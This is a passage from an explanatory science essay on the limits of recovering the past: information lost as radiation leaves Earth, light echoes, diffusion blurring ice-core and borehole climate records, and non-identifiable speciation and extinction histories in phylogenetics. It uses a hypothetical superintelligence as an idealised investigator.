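| Once public, then lost | Most of Sappho's poems | Search for a forgotten copy |
| Too widely copied to lose | The outcome of a recent election | Look it up |

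An interferometer splits a particle's route in two and rejoins the two parts, producing a pattern of light and dark bands. The pattern appears only if nothing anywhere has recorded which route the particle took. Seeing it is therefore evidence that, as Bennett writes, no record of the route remains after the experiment.

Information can move from one class to another. In his slides, Bennett recounts that scribes once copied Sappho's poems widely, but her dialect of Greek died out, teachers stopped teaching the poems, and people discarded or reused the manuscripts. After the emperor Qin Shi Huang had books burned in the third century BC, Confucian scholars wrote many of them out again from memory, but the *Classic of Music* did not survive. The original works of the Carvaka school of Indian philosophy survive only in fragments that its Hindu and Buddhist opponents quoted.

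A superintelligence might do much better than human investigators with the middle two classes. For centuries, Venice held an annual ceremony in which someone dropped a gold ring into the lagoon. Nobody knows where the rings are, but they are presumably still in the mud, and finding them would take better instruments and patience. The lost poems are harder to recover because nobody knows whether a copy still exists.

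Bennett then adds a class for information that once existed in many copies on Earth but has since left it. When a raindrop leaves a crater in mud, reflected light carries copies of its position to anyone nearby for as long as the crater lasts. Once the next rain washes the crater away, no new copies form, and the existing ones continue into space. One of his slides is a 1965 photograph of cracked mud and raindrop craters in a Las Vegas river bed. Rain destroyed them a few days later, and what anyone on Earth now knows about them comes from the photograph.

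### How much leaves the Earth

Heat leaves too, and it carries far more entropy than reflected sunlight. The Earth radiates about as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun, roughly $1.2\times10^{17}$ watts, and the radiation is similar to that of a body at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. By the formula of Alonso-Serrano and Visser, the average photon from such a body has an energy of $2.70\,kT$. The Earth therefore emits about

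$$\frac{1.2\times10^{17}}{2.70\times k\times255}\approx1.3\times10^{37}\ \text{photons per second}$$

The photons leaving the Earth carry 3.9 bits of entropy each, or about $5\times10^{37}$ bits every second in total. Almost none of this concerns anything a historian would want to know, but any information about a past event that has turned into heat is mixed in with it.

Bennett compares this outflow with what the ground can store. Over a year, the outflow comes to about $3\times10^{30}$ bits from each square metre of the Earth's surface. He supposes that rock can hold one durable bit in every cubic nanometre, for example in the arrangement of atoms in its crystals, that the crust is ten kilometres thick, and that a typical rock lasts 100 million years. New rock could then store about $10^{23}$ bits per square metre per year, or one bit for every 30 million that leave. (His slide gives $10^{22}$,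 but his figures multiply to $10^{23}$, and the difference doesn't affect the argument.)

This is still an enormous capacity. A video of the entire surface of the Earth, with a pixel for every square millimetre and a thousand frames a second, would need only about $3\times10^{16}$ bits per square metre per year. Bennett thinks newly formed rock probably does not already contain such a video in scrambled form, even though its crystal defects depend in some way on everything that happened nearby. He reasons that the processes that form the rock mix information about the surface with much more random information, and that the rock keeps too little of the mixture to reveal any particular component.

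He also considers the heat inside the Earth. The vibrations of the planet's atoms have about a million times as much entropy as it radiates in a year, so heat from an event deep underground might stay for hundreds of thousands of years. But an investigator could interpret those vibrations only by comparing them with whatever they had interacted with earlier, and most of that has already left the Earth as radiation. Even a superintelligence that measured every atom in the planet would probably not have enough information to reconstruct the event.

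Bennett also draws a more radical conclusion. If quantum states never collapse, a raindrop that could have fallen in either of two places did both, in different branches of the quantum state. While a record of the place remains on Earth, people in each branch can see only one outcome. After the last record has left, he argues, they have little justification for thinking that one outcome happened and the other did not. Bennett mentions that the physicist Rüdiger Schack would rather regard Sappho's lost poems as real than the quantum state of the universe, and Bennett calls the choice a matter of taste. On either view, an investigator on Earth cannot say where the drop fell, but if Bennett is right, there is no longer a single fact to know from the Earth's point of view.

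### Could anyone get it back?

Light that left the Earth in 1926 is now about 100 light-years away. If space were empty, nothing sent today could overtake it, because nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum. But there is thin gas between the stars, and Bennett considers whether it slows light enough for a very fast pursuer to catch up. He thinks the expansion of the universe probably rules this out, and a rough calculation supports him. Electrons in the gas slow infrared light by about one part in $10^{21}$, so making up a delay of even one second would take tens of trillions of years. The accelerating expansion would carry the light permanently out of reach long before then.

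A mirror already in place when the light arrived could send it back. Bennett accepts that this would work for light that still carries an image or a signal, such as views of the Earth or old television broadcasts, and might even happen by accident. He calls such returned information "extraterrestrial fossils". But for light from 1926 to return today, the mirror would have to be 50 light-years away and have been there since 1976. A superintelligence built now could place mirrors only for events that have yet to happen. Because the universe is expanding, light that leaves the Earth today could never return from a mirror that is now more than about 8 billion light-years away.

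Mirrors cannot do the same for heat. An investigator would need most of the radiation to reconstruct any one event from it, and returning that much would heat the Earth. If a fraction $f$ of the Earth's heat came back and sunlight continued to arrive as before, the temperature at which the Earth radiates would rise to

$$T=\frac{255}{(1-f)^{1/4}}\ \text{kelvin}$$

Returning half the heat the Earth radiates would raise its effective temperature from −18 °C to 30 °C, and returning 90% would raise it to 180 °C. The returning heat would also interact with everything on the ground. Bennett (2019), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, notes that the light now leaving the Earth carries a permanent record because it travels undisturbed through empty space. If a reflective box enclosed the planet, the Earth would absorb and re-emit the light repeatedly until no readable record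 remained.

Distant observers could avoid the overheating, because they could analyse the light where they are and send back only the results. A civilisation 100 light-years away would have received light from the Earth of 1826 in 1926, and a report it sent then could be arriving now. But its telescopes would have to be spread over about 580 million kilometres, nearly four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to distinguish objects one metre apart in visible light. Their mirrors would need the combined area of a disc nearly five times as wide as the Earth to catch just one photon a second from each square metre of sunlit ground.

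Physics does not forbid such telescopes. Someone who had them could recover some of the past by seeing battles, ships and crowds in daylight and clear weather. The telescopes would not reveal events indoors or people's thoughts, and they would not be enough to reconstruct the burnt letter, because the ash and much of the air stayed on Earth. There is no evidence that anyone has such telescopes, and a superintelligence on Earth could not send any out in time to see the past.

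### Light echoes

Astronomers have recovered light that seemed lost for good. In 1572 Tycho Brahe and others saw what looked like a new star but was a supernova, an exploding star. Some of its light set out in other directions, scattered off clouds of interstellar dust towards the Earth, and arrived centuries late because of the detour. Astronomers call this a light echo. In 2008 they recorded the spectrum of an echo from Tycho's supernova and identified the supernova as a type Ia, the explosion of a small, dense star called a white dwarf. Nobody in 1572 could have found this out. Also in 2008, astronomers used another echo to classify the explosion that produced the remnant Cassiopeia A. Light from that explosion first reached the Earth in the 17th century, but few people, if any, noticed it at the time.

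Dust also scatters light that comes from the Earth, so in principle every event outdoors has an echo. The difficulty is the number of photons. Suppose that dust 50 light-years away surrounded the Earth completely and scattered every photon that reached it equally in all directions. This is far more favourable than the real sky. A telescope of area $A$ would then receive

$$N_{\text{received}}=N_{\text{emitted}}\times\frac{A}{4\pi d^2}$$

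where $d$ is the distance to the dust. The table applies this to a telescope with 1,000 square metres of mirror, about as much as the largest one now under construction, in Chile. The supernova is there for comparison, as if one had exploded here.

| Source | Photons emitted | Average number received |
|---|---|---|
| Supernova at its brightest, one second | about $10^{54}$ | $4\times10^{20}$ |
| All the Earth's heat, one second | $1.3\times10^{37}$ | 0.005 |
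| Person standing in sunlight, one hour | about $4\times10^{24}$ | 0.000000001 |
| The burning letter, whole fire | $3\times10^{23}$ | 0.0000000001 |

Astronomers can classify a supernova from its light echo because the supernova is so bright that a tiny fraction of its light is enough for a spectrum. They also need only a few facts about it, which each small sample of the light contains. For the letter, the chance that a single photon from the fire would enter the telescope is about one in ten billion.

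Two further problems would remain even with a much larger telescope. The first is that dust scatters light in many directions, so an echo shows how an event's overall brightness and colour changed but does not form an image of it. A thick cloud also blurs the timing, because light scattered from its far side returns later than light from its near side. If the cloud is one light-day thick, the echo of a single moment lasts about two days. The second problem is that the same dust scatters sunlight, which arrives with the same delay as the light reflected from a person. The Sun emits about $10^{45}$ photons a second, while a person reflects about $10^{21}$.

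If the telescope were as wide as the Earth and the Sun's light did not interfere, it would collect about 14 of the letter's $3\times10^{23}$ photons. That would be enough to estimate the flame's temperature to within about 20%, but not to read the answer.

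## What diffusion leaves of past climates in ice and rock

Snow that fell on Antarctica a million years ago can still be recovered with a good enough drill, whereas light that has left the Earth is out of reach. But the molecules in the snow have moved about ever since it fell, blurring the differences between layers. Heat flow similarly blurs the temperatures in rock. The equations for both kinds of blurring are well known, so scientists can calculate how much detail about the past remains.

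About one in 500 oxygen atoms in water is oxygen-18, which is heavier than ordinary oxygen-16. Water containing oxygen-18 condenses slightly more readily, so air travelling towards the South Pole loses its heavy water first. The colder the air gets, the less oxygen-18 is left for the snow. Scientists measure this as δ¹⁸O, the difference from standard ocean water in parts per thousand (‰). Less negative values mean a warmer climate. The source of the moisture also affects δ¹⁸O, but we can assume for now that δ¹⁸O records temperature exactly.

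Near the surface, water vapour moves through the pores in firn, or old snow. Once the pores close, molecules move through the solid ice far more slowly, though they speed up near the warm base of the ice sheet. The diffusion length, $\sigma$, is the typical distance molecules have moved from their original layer. *How best to recover water-isotope data from ice cores* (Shaw, Laepple and Gkinis, 2023) gives typical values of up to 15 centimetres in firn and estimates of up to 60 centimetres in deep ice.

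Any record of ups and downs is a sum of regular waves, some fast and some slow. Diffusion multiplies the amplitude of a wave with $f$ cycles per metre by

$$H(f)=e^{-(2\pi f\sigma)^2/2}$$

Because $f$ is squared in the exponent, diffusion shrinks fast waves far more than slow ones. The table shows what is left in ice where a metre holds about 16,000 years of snow, as in the deep part of an Antarctic core that Shaw, Laepple and Gkinis simulated.

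| Length of climate cycle | $\sigma$ = 10 cm | $\sigma$ = 21 cm | $\sigma$ = 60 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 99% | 98% | 83% |
| 41,000 years | 97% | 87% | 33% |
| 10,000 years | 60% | 10% | about 0.000001% |

### Undoing the blur

If scientists could measure the ice perfectly, they could restore the original record exactly by dividing each wave by $H(f)$. But every measurement has some error, or noise, and dividing by $H(f)$ magnifies it along with the signal. For the 10,000-year cycle in the last column, the noise would be magnified about a hundred million times.

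Shaw, Münch and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of measurement precision on the resolvable resolution of ice core*, worked out how much detail the noise allows. If $X$ is the original strength of a wave and $N$ is the noise, the measured strength is

$$Y=XH+N$$

The investigator multiplies $Y$ by some factor $G$ to estimate $X$. If $P_0$ is the average of $X^2$ and $P_n$ the average of $N^2$, the average squared error of the estimate is

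$$P_0(1-GH)^2+G^2P_n$$

The first term is the part of the signal that $G$ fails to restore, and the second is the magnified noise. The total is smallest when

$$G=\frac{P_0H}{P_0H^2+P_n}$$

This is the Wiener filter, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It amplifies waves that stand out from the noise and suppresses those that don't. The fraction of a wave's original amplitude that it restores is

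$$A=GH=\frac{P_0H^2}{P_0H^2+P_n}$$

Shaw and colleagues count a wave as recovered if $A$ is at least 0.25. At that point the surviving signal has a third of the power of the noise (power is the square of amplitude). Let SNR be the signal-to-noise ratio before diffusion, $P_0/P_n$. Putting in $H^2=e^{-(2\pi f\sigma)^2}$ and solving for $f$ gives the highest recoverable frequency:

$$f_{\max}=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma}\sqrt{\ln\!\left[\text{SNR}\left(\frac1A-1\right)\right]}$$

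With an SNR of 10 and $A=0.25$, the quantity in square brackets is 30. Its logarithm is 3.40, and the square root of that is 1.84. The shortest recoverable wave is therefore $2\pi\sigma/1.84$, or about 3.4 diffusion lengths. At a depth of 30 metres at Dome C in Antarctica, $\sigma$ is about 8 centimetres, so this limit is 27 centimetres, or about six and a half years of snow. Without the Wiener filter, the limit would be 30 centimetres.

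If signal and noise are both normally distributed, the measurement gives about 0.2 bits of information about a wave's strength at $f_{\max}$, but only about nine millionths of a bit at twice that frequency.

Better instruments reduce the noise, but the SNR is inside a logarithm and a square root, so the resolution improves very slowly.

| Measurement error reduced by a factor of | Shortest recoverable wave, $\sigma$ = 8 cm | Improvement in resolution |
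|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cm | – |
| 10 | 18 cm | 1.5 times |
| 160 | 14 cm | 2 times |
| 1,000,000 | 9 cm | 3 times |

The SNR is a ratio of powers, so reducing the error tenfold raises the SNR a hundredfold. Averaging measurements from many cores also reduces the error, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of cores. Doubling the resolution this way would take 27,000 cores. Improving it tenfold would require an error about $10^{73}$ times smaller.

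Even a perfect measurement would leave some error, because heavy atoms move at random and the number in a given slice of ice varies by chance around the smooth average that the diffusion formula describes. If a superintelligence counted every oxygen-18 atom in one-gram samples, this variation would be about 0.0000001‰, compared with a typical measurement error of 0.1‰ today. Reducing the error 800,000-fold would improve the resolution about three times if today's signal-to-noise ratio is 10. To do better with the same samples, the superintelligence would have to trace the paths of individual molecules backwards, which presents the same difficulties as reconstructing the burnt letter.

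A superintelligence would also need to know the diffusion length, $\sigma$, extremely precisely. Shaw and colleagues (2023) warn that a wrong value makes the filter amplify waves by the wrong amount. A 1% error in $\sigma$ changes the full correction for a wave by about 3% at today's frequency limit and by 36% at three times that frequency.

A better method for reversing the blur would not avoid these limits. Shaw and colleagues point out that any linear method amplifies the signal and noise at a given wavelength equally, so their ratio stays the same. If the original variations and the noise are both normally distributed, the Wiener filter gives the mean of the posterior distribution, and no other method, linear or not, has a smaller average squared error.

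Better measurements help more when the aim is to restore a wave almost completely. With an SNR of 10 and $A=0.9$, the shortest wave that can be restored this well is about 19 diffusion lengths long, and cutting the noise tenfold reduces this to about 2.9.

All these figures assume that the original signal and the noise are "white", meaning equally strong at every frequency. For the signal, this is a fair approximation over periods of up to centuries, because irregular snowfall and redistribution by wind mask the effect of temperature. Over longer periods, slow climate variations are stronger than fast ones, and the formula no longer applies. White noise is a reasonable assumption for samples measured one at a time, but less so for instruments that melt and analyse the ice continuously, because traces of earlier ice affect later readings.

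### The oldest ice core

European scientists have drilled a 2,800-metre core at Little Dome C in East Antarctica for the Beyond EPICA project. An earlier core, from Dome C, went back 800,000 years. The new one should show why ice-age cycles lengthened from roughly 41,000 years to roughly 100,000 between about 1.2 million and 900,000 years ago.

Shaw and colleagues predicted the resolution of this core before anyone had measured its deep ice. They estimated the strength of the original climate signal from the Dome C core and solved the equations numerically, without assuming that the signal was white. With an error of 0.1‰, they expected to recover variations as short as 5 years in ice that is 5,000 years old. In ice 1.5 million years old, the shortest recoverable variation would be longer than 10,000 years. Recovering variations shorter than 10,000 years in that ice would require an error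 of less than 0.02‰.

Ice ages tend to build up slowly and end quickly. A resolution of 10,000 years may be enough to count the 41,000-year cycles, but not to show this asymmetry or how far temperatures overshot when an ice age ended.

Shaw and colleagues also simulated ice from 1.2 million years ago and measured it with errors of 0.1‰ and 0.01‰. The two blurred records looked almost the same. After Wiener filtering, the more precise one was 49% closer to the true history on average.

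The first results from the old ice appeared in May 2026 at a meeting of the European Geosciences Union (EGU). According to the abstracts in EGU's *Beyond EPICA* (2026), the core reaches back at least 1.2 million years, but its layers are orderly only down to 2,506 metres. From there to 2,583 metres, the ice is thinned and distorted and shows no clear evidence of climate cycles. One preliminary model places ice at least 1.47 million years old at about 2,582 metres, inside the distorted zone. If that is right, the prediction for 1.5-million-year-old ice may not apply, because the Wiener filter can reverse blurring but can't restore the order of folded or broken layers. Laepple, Hörhold and colleagues (2026), in *Integrity and Interpretation of the Beyond-EPICA Oldest Ice core isotope record*, are working out which parts between 1.0 and 1.5 million years still contain a coherent climate record.

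Diffusion also affects the air trapped in the ice. Scientists date old ice partly by matching oxygen isotopes in the air to known changes in the Earth's orbit, and the EGU abstracts report that this signal is much weaker in air older than 1.1 million years. The argon-to-nitrogen ratio also varies with the orbit, and it has kept a stronger signal than the oxygen-to-nitrogen ratio, probably because argon diffuses less. An investigator can sometimes get around diffusion by choosing a trace that diffuses less.

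Large, slow changes have survived well. The Beyond EPICA core shows the last reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, about 780,000 years ago, more clearly than the Dome C core. *The first coarse-resolution Beyond EPICA CO2 record covering the Mid-Pleistocene Transition* (Krauss, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) presented the first ice-core measurements able to follow carbon dioxide through the ice ages of that transition. *Ancient ice core could help explain why the ice ages switched rhythm* (Cutts, 2026) reported sharp swings in the gas about a million years ago.

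Measurements of δ¹⁸O are already better than Shaw and colleagues assumed for a typical instrument. Scientists cut one two-metre section into slices 1.25 centimetres thick and measured them with a precision of 0.03‰. Juelsholt, Vinther and colleagues are now testing the Wiener method on real sections of the core (*Assessing the issue of the water isotope signal loss in the BEOIC*, 2026). Another group found that standard models overestimate diffusion in the top 84 metres at the site, so $\sigma$ is still uncertain there.

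### Temperatures in boreholes

When the ground surface warms or cools, the change spreads slowly down into the rock. Scientists can lower a thermometer into a borehole, subtract the steady increase with depth caused by heat from the Earth's interior, and use what remains to infer surface temperatures in earlier centuries. Pollack and Huang (2000), in *Climate Reconstruction from Subsurface Temperatures*, explain that the effects of all surface changes from the past thousand years remain within the top 500 metres or so.

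An ice core has separate layers for separate periods, but in rock the effects of different periods overlap. Heat takes four times as long to travel twice as far, so a warm decade 100 years ago leaves the same temperature pattern as a warm century 1,000 years ago, except that the older pattern extends about three times as deep. The shortest gap between events that an instrument can detect therefore grows in proportion to their age. If it can just distinguish events a decade apart from 100 years ago, it can distinguish events from 1,000 years ago only if they were at least a century apart.

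Suppose the surface was either 1 °C warmer than usual for a decade or 0.1 °C warmer for a century, with both periods centred on 500 years ago. In uniform rock, today's temperatures in the two cases would differ by at most 0.00002 °C at any depth. Electrical borehole thermometers are precise to about 0.01 °C.

*The extent of temporal smearing in surface-temperature histories derived from borehole temperature* (Clow 1992) uses a method developed by the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert. For each date, the method finds the combination of measurements that depends as much as possible on the surface temperature around that date and as little as possible on other periods. The result is always an average over some window of time. Narrower windows magnify the measurement noise more, so the investigator has to choose between a precise average over a long period and a very uncertain one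 over a short period.

Harris and Chapman (1998), in *Geothermics and climate change*, applied Clow's results to 15 boreholes in Utah. To keep the error in surface temperature to 0.1 °C, they needed a time window 1.5 to 2 times as long as the age of the event. A climate event around 1700 would therefore have had to last 400 to 600 years to show up. The Little Ice Age, a cool period, lasted about 300 years, so these boreholes could not resolve it.

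The National Research Council's *Boreholes* (2006) gives a somewhat better resolution for boreholes in rock and permafrost, of a few decades around 1900 and a few centuries around 1500. It describes the surface signal as "irrecoverably smeared" and says no clear signal survives from before about 1500. Boreholes in ice reach further back because they are deep and the ice is pure and uniform. In Greenland they show that at its coldest, about 25,000 years ago, the last ice age was 20 to 25 °C colder than today. Diffusion did not erase this signal because the change was large and lasted thousands of years.

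The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, gives uncertainties of only 0.04 °C in 1900, 0.10 °C in 1800 and 0.20 °C in 1500 for the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere. These uncertainties apply to a smoothed history, so they can be small even when the resolution is very poor. They do not mean that the temperature of the year 1500 itself can be inferred to within 0.20 °C.

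### Ill-posed problems and sharp-looking curves

Calculating today's borehole temperatures from a known surface temperature history is straightforward, but inferring the history from the temperatures is an inverse problem. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill posed.

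Reversing diffusion fails the third condition. In the borehole example, an error of 0.00002 °C is enough to make a mild century look like a hot decade. Pollack and Huang warn that fitting a history to every detail of the measurements magnifies the noise and produces climate events that never happened.

Scientists therefore add information or restrict the possible answers. Beltrami, Matharoo and Smerdon (2015), in *Ground surface temperature and continental heat gain*, divided a thousand years into 20 steps of 50 years but kept only five independent patterns of change, because the data could not reliably determine the other 15. They tested this on 1,000 copies of an artificial borehole with different random errors. In the best case, the uncertainty was about 0.02 °C for the most recent century. With measurements only every ten metres, it reached 0.3 °C at 500 years ago. Even without random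 errors, the method smoothed the sharp changes in the true history.

Another option is to start from a prior, such as an expected climate history. Harris and Chapman's equation for the result, applied to a single feature of the history and ignoring noise, is

$$\text{estimate}=R\times\text{truth}+(1-R)\times\text{prior}$$

where $R$ is the resolution, between 0 for data that contain nothing about the feature and 1 for data that determine it completely. (For the Wiener filter, $R$ is the fraction $A$ and the prior is zero.)

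Suppose that in a climate model, the 1520s are 2 °C colder than usual, and an investigator uses this as the prior for a borehole where $R$ is 0.01 for a single decade that long ago. If the 1520s were actually normal, the estimate will still be 1.98 °C colder than usual. The final curve will fit the borehole temperatures and show a sharp cold decade, but that dip comes entirely from the model and would be almost the same whatever the weather in the 1520s had been.

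If repeating the calculation with a different prior changes a feature of the result, that feature did not come from the data. Pollack and Huang start by assuming that the temperature never changed. This assumption makes real events look smaller than they were, but it does not add events from anyone's theory of the past.

A realistic-looking curve can be less accurate than a smooth one. An investigator who finds the Wiener result too smooth could add random fast variations of the size the climate normally has. Where the data contain no information about these variations, adding them doubles the average squared error, because the invented variations are unrelated to the real ones.

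If written accounts from the 1520s describe frozen rivers and failed harvests, a superintelligence should include them in its prior, because they are real evidence. It would then know about the cold decade from the accounts, and the borehole temperatures could at most show that the accounts don't conflict with the long-term average.

### What better instruments could still gain

More precise measurements could still usefully improve the resolution of ice records. Shaw and colleagues report that laboratories have reached a precision of 0.005‰ by measuring each sample for two to three hours. In the example with an SNR of 10, improving the precision from 0.1‰ to 0.005‰ would improve the resolution by a factor of about 1.7. Shaw and colleagues expected the ice between 800,000 and 1.5 million years old to occupy only about 75 metres of the Beyond EPICA core, so spending hours on each sample is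 feasible.

In rock, lower noise helps more. For an idealised borehole, endlessly deep and in uniform rock, with the same SNR of 10 and the same 25% criterion, tenfold lower noise would about double the resolution on a logarithmic scale of age. A millionfold reduction would improve it nearly eightfold. But better thermometers alone won't achieve this, because most of the noise comes from the ground. Harris and Chapman put the total uncertainty at about 0.1 °C in western Utah, where the thermometer contributed less than 0.01 °C. The rest came mainly from differences in how well the rock conducts heat. A superintelligence could map the rock around a borehole much more thoroughly than anyone has done, and compare many boreholes to separate the regional climate from local disturbances.

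A superintelligence could learn more about individual years from tree rings and the yearly layers of mud in some lakes. These record annual variations, and each ring or layer stays separate from its neighbours. A single old tree can therefore show differences between consecutive summers in the 1520s that no thermometer in a borehole could detect.

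## Different pasts that predict the same data

Even perfect and unlimited data could not settle some questions about the past, because different histories predict exactly the same data. Ice cores, by contrast, differ slightly between any two climate histories, however much diffusion has blurred them, so better measurements would always sharpen their record a little.

Suppose someone repeatedly throws a red die and a blue die together, and a witness reports only the sum. One of the dice is loaded. After enough throws, an investigator can work out exactly how it is loaded, because the loading affects how often each sum occurs. But the sums have the same probabilities whichever die is loaded, so no number of throws will reveal whether it is the red or the blue.

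A quantity is identifiable if different values of it always give different probability distributions for the data. Dieselhorst and Stadler (2026), in *Information on hidden birth events restores identifiability in phylodynamic inference*, state the definition for a whole model. If $\theta$ stands for all the unknowns and $D$ for the data, the model is identifiable when

$$P(D\mid\theta)=P(D\mid\theta')\ \text{for all } D\quad\text{implies}\quad\theta=\theta'$$

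If two different values $\theta$ and $\theta'$ give the same distribution, Bayes' rule reduces to

$$\frac{P(\theta\mid D)}{P(\theta'\mid D)}=\frac{P(\theta)}{P(\theta')}$$

If a superintelligence initially thought the red die was three times as likely as the blue one to be loaded, it would therefore still think so after a billion throws.

Scarce data are a different problem. Suppose a die lands on six 17% of the time instead of 16.7%. This difference only reaches twice the typical random error after about 50,000 throws, but the bias is identifiable because more throws will eventually reveal it. Rannala and Yang (2025) point out in *Reading tree leaves*, a review of methods for inferring how species arose and died out, that identifiability also depends on the type of data. With the dice, an investigator who saw the red die's results separately could soon tell which one was loaded.

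### Extinct species and the tree of the living

Biologists use DNA to work out when the ancestors of living species branched apart. They try to infer from the resulting tree how often species formed and how often they died out. Mutations can make ancestral traits and the oldest branchings impossible to recover, but suppose an investigator has the correct tree, with an exact date for every branching.

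The usual model is the birth–death process. At time $\tau$ before the present, each species splits in two at rate $\lambda(\tau)$ and dies out at rate $\mu(\tau)$. Both rates can change over time but are the same for all species at any one time. The tree includes a fraction $\rho$ of the species alive today.

Louca and Pennell (2020), in *Extant timetrees are consistent with a myriad of diversification histories*, proved that for every history of this kind, infinitely many others give exactly the same probability distribution for the tree. They call such a set of histories a congruence class. Two histories belong to the same class if and only if they agree on two quantities:

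$$\rho\,\lambda(0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda-\mu+\frac{1}{\lambda}\frac{d\lambda}{d\tau}$$

The first is the present speciation rate multiplied by the fraction of living species that the tree includes. The second, which must match at all times, is the pulled diversification rate, $r_p$. When the speciation rate is constant, $r_p$ equals the speciation rate minus the extinction rate.

The ambiguity arises because a branching appears in the tree only if both of the resulting lines have living descendants in it. If $P(\tau)$ is the probability that a species alive at time $\tau$ has such descendants, the lines in the tree visibly branch at the rate

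$$\lambda_p=\lambda P$$

In this model all species have the same rates at any given time, so the dates of the branchings contain all the information in the tree, and their distribution depends only on $\lambda_p$. Higher extinction makes $P$ smaller, and higher speciation can compensate exactly. Louca and Pennell show that one can choose almost any extinction history $\mu^*$ and then find the matching speciation history by solving

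$$\frac{d\lambda^*}{d\tau}=\lambda^*\,(r_p-\lambda^*+\mu^*)$$

For example, suppose each species splits at a constant rate of 0.25 per million years and dies out at a constant rate of 0.15, and the tree includes every living species. Then $r_p$ is 0.1. Setting extinction to zero and solving the equation gives a second history, with the speciation rate

$$\lambda^*(\tau)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.6\,e^{-0.1\tau}}$$

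At present this equals 0.25, as the first condition requires. It also meets the second condition. For example, the slope term at present is −0.15, and 0.25 − 0.15 is again 0.1.

The same method works for higher extinction. The table compares three histories from this congruence class for a group that now has 1,000 species. Species numbers are approximate averages.

| Extinction rate | Speciation rate 20 million years ago | Speciation rate today | Species alive 20 million years ago | Species that have died out |
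|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 59 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 135 | 1,500 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 217 | 4,400 |

The speciation rate has more than doubled in the first history, stayed constant in the second and fallen in the third. In all three, about 59 of the species alive 20 million years ago have living descendants, and only those appear in the tree. Even a superintelligence could not tell from a million such trees whether thousands of species had died out or none.

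Louca and Pennell found the same ambiguity in real data. They fitted smoothly changing speciation and extinction rates to a tree of 79,874 living seed plant species, then constructed a congruent history in which both rates followed the opposite trend over the past 100 million years. In one of their simulated examples, a mass extinction is congruent with a temporary drop in speciation.

With enough data, an investigator can still estimate $\lambda_p$ at every time from a tree, and also today's speciation rate if $\rho$ is known. Since $P$ can't exceed 1, the true speciation rate was never below $\lambda_p$. In the example, $\lambda_p$ was 0.197 two million years ago, so the tree rules out a speciation rate that was 0.125 then and has since doubled.

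### Restricting the possible histories

Two years after Louca and Pennell's proof, Legried and Terhorst proved in *A class of identifiable phylogenetic birth–death models* (2022) that the rates are identifiable if they are step functions, which stay constant between jumps. This requires knowing $\rho$ and having a large enough tree, and more than eight branchings per step is enough. In *Identifiability and inference of phylogenetic birth–death models* (2023), they extended the result to rates made up of any finite number of polynomial pieces, which can be smooth.

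The two results are compatible, even though step functions can approximate any smooth history as closely as one likes. Only the middle history in the table has constant rates. The other two have curved speciation rates, so someone who allows only step functions excludes them before looking at the data.

This is harmless if the rates were step functions. But suppose the first history is the true one, and an investigator assumes that both rates were constant. Given unlimited data, the investigator will find a perfect fit, conclude with complete confidence that speciation was 0.25 and extinction 0.15, and infer 1,500 extinct species that never existed. Louca and Pennell explain that fitting a restricted set of histories generally finds the one closest to the true history's congruence class, and that this fitted history may be far from the true one.

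Morlon, Robin and Hartig (2022), in *Studying speciation and extinction dynamics from phylogenies*, defend biologists' usual practice of comparing a few hypotheses chosen in advance, for example that speciation slows down as a new group fills the available habitats. Most congruent alternatives match no hypothesis anyone has proposed. Where several histories fit equally well, Morlon and colleagues would prefer the simplest, or use a prior based on biological knowledge. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the best-supported hypothesis is usually the one closest to the truth.

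Using a prior is legitimate, and in the example it easily rules out the history without extinction, since fossils show that most species that ever lived have died out. But by Bayes' rule, any preference between congruent histories comes entirely from the prior. Simplicity favours the constant rates in the middle row over the rates in the last row. Simplicity also helped to find the starting value of the logistic map, but only because someone had chosen a round number. Climate and competition affect speciation, so there is no similar reason to expect its rate to have been constant for tens of millions of years.

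The prior's influence can be hard to notice in a complicated analysis. *The nature and prevalence of diversification rate shifts* looked for changes in the rates of speciation, extinction or both along branches of the tree of life. The number of changes in both at once was close to what the prior predicted, and the prior depended on how many rate categories the researchers used to simplify the calculation. Changes in speciation alone were more common than the prior predicted, so the data did influence that result.

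Kopperud, Magee and Höhna (2023), in *Rapidly changing speciation and extinction rates can be inferred*, argue that biologists can still detect fast changes in these rates. According to Rannala and Yang, Kopperud and colleagues found that many apparently congruent histories are impossible because they need negative extinction rates, so the range of possible histories may be much narrower than an infinite set suggests.

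*Potential survival of some, but not all, diversification methods* points out that Louca and Pennell's theorem also covers only models in which all species have the same rates at any given time. If some lines branch faster than others, both the shape of the tree and its dates contain information. *Parameter identifiability of a multitype pure-birth model of speciation* (Dragomir, Allman and Rhodes, 2022) proves that a model with several types of species is identifiable in nearly all cases, apart from which type gets which label, even if the types are unobserved. The proof assumes that no species dies out. Rannala and Yang report that studies of more general models with extinction have reached contradictory conclusions.

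### When the rates are identifiable but the data are too few

Even when the rates are identifiable, a real tree may contain too little information to estimate them. Legried and Terhorst consider two histories with the same difference between speciation and extinction, but with speciation higher by a small fraction $\eta$ in one of them. If both were equally likely beforehand, no method can choose the right one from a tree of $N$ species with a probability greater than

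$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{\eta\sqrt N}{2}\right)$$

For a difference of $\eta = 5\%$ and a tree of 100 species, this is 62.5%. To choose reliably, an investigator needs far more than $1/\eta^2 = 400$ species.

In a more extreme example, Rannala and Yang simulated a group that began 170 million years ago and branched at a rate of 0.025 per million years. A mass extinction 66 million years ago killed three quarters of its species, after which the rate rose to 0.125. The simulation ended with about 21,800 living species. They then tried to estimate the two branching rates from the tree, using the correct model and the true date and severity of the extinction.

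The estimate of the recent rate was precise, but the older rate was so uncertain that it was difficult to tell whether the rate had changed. All the living species descended from just four lines that existed before the extinction, so the tree contained only three branchings from that period. An estimate of a constant rate from three branchings typically has an error of more than half the rate. Adding species from later branchings would not help, because they would descend from the same four lines.

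### Evidence of hidden branchings

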